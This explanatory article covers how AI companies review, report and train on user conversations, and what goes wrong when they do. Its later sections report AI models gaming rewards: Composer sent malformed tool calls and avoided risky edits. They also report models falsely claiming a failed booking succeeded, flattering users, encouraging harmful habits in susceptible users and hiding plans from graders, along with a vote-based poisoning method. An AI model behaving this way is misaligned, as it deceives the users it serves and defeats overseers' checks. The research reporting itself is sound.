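Attackers are far rarer than most of the failures that graders look for, so false flags are an even bigger problem here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, that 100 of them are preparing an attack, and that a detector catches 90 of those 100. Strict reviewers refer 80% of the real threats they read and 1% of the innocent users. Under looser criteria they refer 90% of the real threats and 5% of the innocent users. The last three columns give the number of innocent people referred for each real threat:

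| Innocent users the detector flags | No human review | Strict review | Looser review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,111 | 139 | 617 |
| 0.1% | 1,111 | 14 | 62 |
| 0.01% | 111 | 1.4 | 6 |

In the middle row, strict reviewers refer 72 real threats and 1,000 innocent people. Looser reviewers refer 81 real threats and 5,000 innocent people. The looser criteria therefore catch nine more attackers but add 4,000 false referrals, or about 444 for each additional attacker. Someone might reasonably accept that ratio to prevent a school shooting, but it can't be seen from the looser reviewers' average of 62 false referrals per real threat.

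OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is about one for every 4.5 million of its 900 million weekly users. Even if every referral were mistaken, there would be far fewer false accusations than in the example. But so few referrals could also mean that the company still misses many real threats.

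Companies can report many more cases when they don't have to predict what a user will do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. A reviewer can often tell whether an image is illegal, but can't tell from a conversation whether the user will attack someone.

### Should companies report more?

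*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the Raine family's law firm, Edelson PC, argues for wider reporting. Employees had read the conversations and some wanted to call the police, but their leaders decided against it. The firm has an interest in the question, but the argument doesn't depend on its lawsuit. A chatbot company may be the only one that knows of a plan. It doesn't need to be certain before it calls the police, because they can check whether the person owns weapons or has made threats before, and because a mistaken referral, unlike a death, can be put right afterwards.

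How easily a mistaken report can be put right depends on what the police do. In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his messages to the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. Over almost two months he had written to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* reports that officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and that the head of the state's cybercrime unit considers OpenAI's information corroborated. The man denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. A court released him after 54 days in custody because the investigation was taking too long, and prosecutors had not charged him by then.

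His case is hard to count as either a success or a false alarm, because no one can know whether he would have committed murder if the police had not intervened. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts consulted for BBC News Brasil stress that such evidence needs the full context of the conversation (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*). A reply could show that the model had encouraged the user, or that the user was writing a story with it.

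Privacy and mental-health advocates fear such false accusations, and they also fear that people will stop asking for help. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may describe them to a chatbot because he is afraid to tell anyone else. If he believes that the police might read the conversation, he may say nothing, and neither the model nor a reviewer can help him. Wider reporting could therefore reduce how many real threats the company detects. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning when it keeps adults' self-harm conversations from the police, but a user can't always know how a reviewer will classify what he writes.

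The evidence on both effects is thin. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes how angrily many people reacted when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. Their anger doesn't show that anyone in distress stopped writing. OpenAI's prevalence estimates don't show this either, because they date from two months after the disclosure and include no earlier figure. The company could test for an effect by running the same grader on stored conversations from before and after the disclosure, but it would have to separate any drop from changes in the model and in who uses it.

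OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer. Police arrested the farmer on June 19, so his case can't be among the 200 referrals that OpenAI counted from July onwards. Rijo notes that the company gives no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter.

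OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including the outcomes of referrals. Outsiders would need to know how many people the company referred only because of the looser criteria, and what the police found in those cases.

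## How do logged outputs become training data?

A company has to train a model to change how it responds to dangerous conversations, because reviewing them does not change the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use some of their consumers' conversations for training.

Suppose a network administrator asks a coding assistant for a script that lists which computers in her office are switched on. The script stops at the first computer that doesn't respond, and she tells the assistant. It sends a corrected version that skips unresponsive ones. She accepts it into her files and clicks thumbs up. A safety classifier has also flagged her first request, because attackers scan networks too.

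### From the log to a tested model

A typical pipeline takes such an exchange through seven steps:

1. A program checks whether the administrator's settings allow training, and drops the conversation if they don't.
2. Software removes identifying details, such as her name and the addresses of the office's computers.
3. Filters remove duplicates and unsafe material. If one account sent the same request 10,000 times, the model would otherwise learn from it 10,000 times.
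4. Engineers select conversations that are likely to teach the model something. This one qualifies because it contains a mistake and its correction.
5. People, models or the user's own actions supply a label, here that the second script was better.
6. The company trains a candidate model on the selected examples.
7. It compares the candidate with the current model on fixed tests, and often in an A/B test, which gives the new model to randomly chosen users and the old one to the rest.

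Companies describe the early steps only briefly. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI commits to taking steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data, but not to removing all of it.

Selecting which logged outputs to train on can change the data greatly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users had put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They also tried to filter out examples that would teach the model that refusing a harmful request is bad. The filter barely helped, so they kept those examples and relied on a separate safety score during training.

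### How users' reactions can mislead

Few users rate answers, so companies also infer labels from what people do next. Every such signal has more than one possible explanation:

| Signal in the log | Usual reading | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The answer was good | The user liked the tone, or was saying goodbye |
| Request for a new answer | The first answer was poor | The user wanted a second option |
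| Edit to the answer | The changed part was wrong | The user prefers another style |
| Accepted code | The code was right | The user did not read it, or planned to fix it later |
| Later complaint | The answer was wrong | The user had left out a requirement |

A user's inaction can also produce a label. RLinf, an open-source project for training models by trial and error, built a code-completion system that learns from its users. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when a programmer spends 11 seconds checking whether a suggestion is correct.

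Accepted code is a more plentiful signal, but a model can raise its acceptance rate without becoming more useful. GitHub first tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company then realized this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began also to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports live tests in which a filter that hid weak suggestions raised the acceptance rate but lowered the share of code that the tool completed.

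The software around the model also affects the signals. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a change that stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Users then dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, even though the model was the same. An engineer who saw only the dismissal counts might have concluded that the model had improved.

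Praise from users can be a misleading training signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined user reactions in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users praised the model after getting it to break its rules, to encourage it to go further. A company that trained its model on every praised answer would teach it to comply with such requests.

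### Imitating the corrected answer

The simplest way to use the administrator's exchange is to pair her first request with the corrected script and train the model to write that script straight away. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model to make each word of the chosen answer more probable, given the request and the words before it. The training example can leave out the failed script and the complaint.

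Training a model to imitate good answers doesn't show it what is wrong with bad ones, which is one reason GitHub added reinforcement learning to Copilot's training. In this example, the model would learn to write a script that skips machines that don't respond, but nothing would directly discourage it from writing one that stops when it reaches them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether users' complaints help produce better examples for models to imitate. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. With the WildChat conversations, using the complaints in the rewrites raised Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. But it lowered Mistral's score on WildBench, which contains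 longer and more detailed requests, from 51.66 to 31.80. Vicuna's scores also rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench.

The researchers suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. On fully labelled conversations, their program for spotting complaints and praise found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback.

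### Learning which answer is better

Preference data uses both scripts. Call the corrected script A and the first one B. A reward model, a separate model that scores answers, gives each a number r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that someone prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

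The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82%.

Engineers train the reward model on many pairs, with a penalty of −ln P for each, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the administrator preferred A, the penalty is about 0.20. If she preferred B, it is about 1.70, and training raises B's score relative to A's. The finished reward model can score answers that no user has seen. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a second penalty for moving too far from the original model.

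The administrator's pair is not quite a fair comparison, because the assistant wrote A after reading her complaint. Two answers to an identical request, such as an original and a regenerated one, make a fairer comparison, as long as the log records which one the user preferred.

Meta's heart reactions do not come in pairs. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the probability that a single reply would get a heart, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety that had learned from paid annotators' judgements. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best. The researchers then gave the old model and two new ones to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each:

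| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The test was large and randomized, so the training very probably caused the increase. But the starting rate was 0.1%, so a 28% increase is only about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both new models, and helpfulness fell further in the model trained with more weight on hearts. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and too much weight on hearts led to endings like "Bye! Sending Love!"

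Meta has a commercial reason to value the hearts users give its chatbot's replies. In its data, new users who hearted 10 percentage points more of the replies they received had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. That correlation doesn't show that the answers were more accurate or useful.

### Learning from live use

The methods described so far can work from an old log. In live reinforcement learning, a company releases a model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and releases it again, sometimes within hours.

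Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

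0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The model never has to state the probability of acceptance. Training makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one, so over many suggestions the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely.

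The calculation behind each update assumes that the reactions are to the current model. After an update, the existing reactions are to the previous model, so Cursor has to release the updated model to collect new ones. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

By Cursor's own measurements, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about 1% more suggestions for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the benefit would then have come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which some programmers find distracting.

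In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for its coding agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor reports that it can collect billions of tokens of usage data, compute rewards, update the model, test it and release it in about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't publish the sample size or margin of error. In the administrator's case, the reward would depend on whether the script was still in her files later and whether she complained.

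Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent sent a malformed tool call, so the agent learned to send one on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users expose such behavior better than a simulation does, because a simulation just records a higher score. That is true of behavior that annoys users, but behavior that pleases them, such as flattery, may look like an improvement.

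Microsoft's developers have a language model, rather than users, grade Copilot's suggestions during training. They use users' reactions to compare finished versions. In an A/B test, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions with the newest model and the editor changes that came with it, but the result was not statistically significant after the developers corrected for multiple comparisons. Grading with a model keeps weak candidates away from users, but the developers found that pre-release tests did not perfectly predict users' behaviour.

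### Do complaints improve a model?

The administrator's complaint contains information that a thumbs down would lack, because it describes the fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages without a reward model or any labels. They compare how probable each word of the original answer is before and after the model reads the user's next message:

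score of a word = ln [P(word, given the request and the complaint) / P(word, given the request alone)]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the answer. Suppose the line that stops the script has a probability of 40% at first, but only 10% once the complaint is added to the model's input. Its score is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes that line less likely. Lines that the complaint does not affect score close to zero.

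Researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the answers, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. A larger version improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five tests, and two Olmo models improved, but by less than 2 points on any test. In a separate test reported in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), human judges preferred models trained on users' conversations to the original Llama model in 72.6% or 74.0% of comparisons, depending on the training method.

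These gains sit awkwardly beside the losses that Liu and colleagues found on WildBench. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in the judging. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, and checked how often each revision fixed the problem:

| Source of the faults | Model revising | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
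|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted by the researchers | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

They then asked a strong model which revision was better in the real cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A judge with this weakness would understate the value of feedback, and Liu and colleagues used a model as the judge for both benchmarks.

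The argument is strong for the planted faults, where the researchers knew the right answer and human checks agreed well with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, so it's uncertain how many of those faults the revisions fixed. The experiment also tested revised answers, not models trained on them, so it doesn't show that Liu and colleagues' trained models were better than their scores indicated.

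Both sides agree that companies cannot use every complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge which feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% of it passed. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is stating her own preference, but a model trained on her message might start leaving out cheese for everyone. The administrator's complaint would pass, because nobody who asks for that script wants it to stop halfway.

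### Training safety classifiers on flagged conversations

The flag on the administrator's request is useful for training a different model, the classifier. If a reviewer finds the exchange harmless, the company can add it to the classifier's training set as an example of what not to flag. The company can also add real attempts to break into a network as examples of what to flag. Google says it uses Gemini conversations to update its safety classifiers, and Anthropic hopes that consumers' chats will make its detectors more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

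A company that trains its next classifier only on flagged conversations can correct false alarms but not misses. Reviewers never see a harmful request that the current classifier fails to flag, so the next classifier may miss it too. The company also needs labels for a random sample of unflagged conversations, or another source of missed cases, such as user reports.

### What users agree to

Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the company announced that it would ask Free, Pro and Max users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had to answer by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change applies only to new chats and old ones that the user resumes.

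The table compares these terms with OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google last updated the notice in June 2026 and its accompanying Q&A in July.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | On by default | User chooses | While "Keep Activity" is on |
| Storage with training on | Chats stay in the user's history | Five years | 18 months by default |
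| Storage with training off | Chats stay in the user's history | 30 days | 72 hours |
| If the user sends feedback | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic keeps the feedback for five years | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats and keep them for up to three years |
| Business products | No training by default | Consumer terms do not apply | No training outside the customer's organization without permission |

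If human reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years rather than 18 months, even if the user deletes it.

Turning off training does not stop storage or review. Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons when Keep Activity is off, and OpenAI may keep Temporary Chats for up to 30 days, though it never trains on them. The setting also does not cover everything a user does. If the administrator had switched off training in ChatGPT and then clicked thumbs up, she could have let OpenAI train on the whole conversation, including details of her office network. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for data from the programmer's working environment, and the main switch does not change it.

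Companies may still use some chats after a user opts out of training, including for safety work. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, even when a personal user has turned training off. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve those systems. Google may also turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services, whatever the user's settings.

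Opting out mainly limits future training. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out, and Anthropic promises to exclude deleted conversations from future training. Neither step removes a conversation's influence from a model already trained on it. To be sure of removing that influence, the company would have to retrain the model without the conversation.

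## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its own logs?

The quickest way to undo a training mistake is to restore the previous model, because retraining takes time. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them.

### Rewarding what users like

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said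 it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

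For example, suppose a user states something false. The primary signal scores a correction 1 point above a reply that agrees, while user ratings score the agreeing reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the correction leads by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing reply leads by 0.2 points.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how far such a lead moves a model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes training on a reward model.) In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply y according to its reward r:

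new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

The number β describes how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If β is 5 and the model agreed with 20% of false claims before this training, the first set of weights would reduce that share to less than 1%. The second set would double it to 40%, even though agreeing scores only 0.2 points higher. The formula also implies that training amplifies habits the model already has, so it would do little to increase agreement when the model is so confident of a fact that it almost never agrees with the false version.

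OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead. The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, which a model that has learned to earn approval should do well on.

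### How much do people prefer agreement?

Researchers at Meta found a weaker preference for agreement than this story might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a grader to score how far replies agreed with users in three public collections of preference data. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

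| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and rewarding a model for agreeing with a correct claim does no harm in itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that people generally teach models to flatter.

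But the second row is less reassuring for a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest to ordinary users rating their own conversations, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Even a small preference can matter, because the formula above magnifies it as β grows.

Replacing users with a model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that a judge might turn into instructions to reward agreement. A small Llama model trained with judges that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges played them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to cause it. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

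Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it generally did.

### Manipulation of susceptible users

Training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with a second model, which played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers then trained the first model on those ratings.

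In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, and within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about habits such as drug abuse and rewarded the model for supporting those habits, so it learned to encourage them.

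Most real users would presumably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the groups apart by the background information that came with each conversation, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

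If 2% of users were susceptible and the model gave harmful advice to all of them but no one else, 98% of its conversations would look normal, and an average over all users would barely change. At that proportion, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test prompts did not resemble conversations with the targeted users. The researchers conclude that finding the behaviour may require inspecting outputs from the kind of conversations used in training, which usually only the company can do.

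The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real products. Real people may not react as the simulated users did, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. Larger Gemma 2 models from Google also learned problematic behaviour, so the effect was not specific to one model.

### Model collapse

Even unrated outputs can damage a model's successors. If each new model learns mainly from text the previous one wrote, small errors accumulate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases, and by the late stage, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

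A simple case shows why. Suppose that the lengths of a model's replies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words. Draw 100 lengths at random, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 lengths from the new distribution, and so on. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. For a sample x₁ to x₁₀₀ with mean m, it gives

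new variance = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x₁₀₀ − m)²] / 100.

The sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is on average too small by a factor of 99/100. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, and after 100 rounds

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

of it is left. With that variance, the standard deviation is about 60 words. At first, roughly 1 reply in 370 was more than 300 words longer or shorter than the average. Now only about 1 in 1.4 million is, although the typical reply looks much the same.

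Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the variance still shrinks to zero in each run. The average across runs stays constant only because the variance temporarily grows very large in a few of them. A typical run loses about 1% of its variance per round.

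When each model is trained on the previous model's output, a word that by chance doesn't appear in one round's text can never return, because the next model isn't trained on it. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that appears c times in the original text survives k rounds with a probability of at least about 1 − e^(−c/k). This guarantees a word that appears ten times only about a 10% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that appears 1,000 times has a chance above 99.99%.

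Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34, and later generations did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

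### Keeping the original data

The loss was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round. They also trained those models for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain part of the difference, but later work also suggests that keeping the original data helps. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the new stories to all the old ones.

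They also explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the training set and add only 1/i² as much error. The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first round, however many rounds follow. A larger dataset is not enough by itself. When the researchers enlarged the training set at the same rate but filled it only with the latest model's text, performance still declined, though more slowly.

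This evidence is limited because the "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the largest language model had 125 million parameters. In a similar test with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Other researchers dispute how well the remedy works. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays the collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on all the accumulated data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

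Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues also count a model that stops improving. Both results can be true, since keeping the original data could stop the error from growing and still leave a model worse than it would have been without the synthetic text.

*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, estimates how long total collapse takes in a simple model with a fixed set of possible outcomes. The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round and 50,000 equally common words, total collapse would take on the order of ten million rounds. The paper concludes that, if this model is taken at face value, total collapse is not a present threat. Rare words would disappear much sooner, though.

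*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source, such as a model that itself learns only from stable data. A model collapses when it learns, directly or through others, from models that have no stable source.

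A company's logs are better training data than the text used in most of these experiments. Users write half of each conversation, bringing in new material with their questions and correcting mistakes, as the network administrator in the previous section did when her script failed. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable. But the answers in a log still come from the old model. If that model answers questions about an uncommon programming language badly, programmers who use the language may leave, and the next training set will then contain even fewer examples of it.

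### Traits that survive filtering

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggests that a fault can pass to the next model even if a company removes every conversation in which the fault appears. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. The text never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, and could be as effusive about them as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

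The trait passes from teacher to student only if both started from the same model. A plausible explanation is that the trait slightly changes many of the teacher's internal settings, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting settings learns to imitate those numbers, its settings shift in the same direction, so it picks up the trait too. Imitating the numbers wouldn't shift a different model's settings that way. A filter that looks for mentions of cats can't remove the signal, because no individual number contains it.

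Companies often meet this condition when they train on their own logs, because an updated model frequently starts from the same base as the model that wrote the answers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If a sycophantic version had written the logged answers, deleting the flattering ones might not have prevented the next version from being sycophantic too.

However, subliminal learning may be much weaker with ordinary logs, which contain answers to millions of different people rather than one teacher's number sequences. According to the 2026 paper, it is also an artifact of LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If so, it may pose little risk to a company that updates all of a model's parameters. Researchers have seen the effect in open models from Alibaba and Google, but it was most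 reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the 2026 paper studies open models and can't settle what caused the effect in OpenAI's.

### Users who vote to change the model

A user can also rate answers dishonestly, to change what the model tells other people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user with no special access could do this through prompts and votes alone. The model gives varying answers to the same prompt, and the user votes for the ones that suit their purpose. If the company then trains on the votes, those answers become more likely for everyone.

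Hillel and colleagues used the method to make a model accept invented facts, write less secure code and repeat false financial news. They found that preference training, which developers often think of as a way to adjust a model's tone, can also change what the model treats as true.

Sparse ratings make the problem worse. Suppose users rate 1 in 1,000 answers, and 10,000 answers a month concern some obscure company. Honest users would produce about ten ratings of those answers, so one determined person could easily outvote them. On a popular subject, the same person's votes would be outnumbered by thousands of others. An AI company that looked only at the overall balance of ratings would notice nothing in either case.

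### When training spoils the audit

A company that trains a model on the results of its own audits can lose its means of noticing all these faults. Engineers may be tempted to use a grader's verdicts as a reward because they already have them for millions of outputs. But this can teach the model to avoid the verdict without removing the fault. In experiments, models have sometimes learned a subtler form of the behaviour that the grader does not recognize.

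Training a model against a grader can make an auditor underestimate how often the model fails. Suppose a model produces 100 failures in every 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches 90 of them. After training, the model produces only 50 failures, 9 of the kind that the grader catches and 41 of the kind that it misses. The catch rate has dropped to 18%, but an auditor who still assumes it is 90% will see 9 flags and estimate 10 failures. The auditor will only discover the error by checking outputs that the grader passed.

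If graders could read a model's reasoning traces and penalize bad plans, the model might learn to omit a bad plan from its trace but still follow it. OpenAI says it therefore hides reasoning traces from graders during reinforcement learning, so that a model loses no reward if its trace shows an intention to cheat.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of training doesn't guarantee honest reasoning traces. In their experiment with simulated users, Williams and colleagues trained a model only on its answers, but this changed its reasoning too. When they later asked the trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

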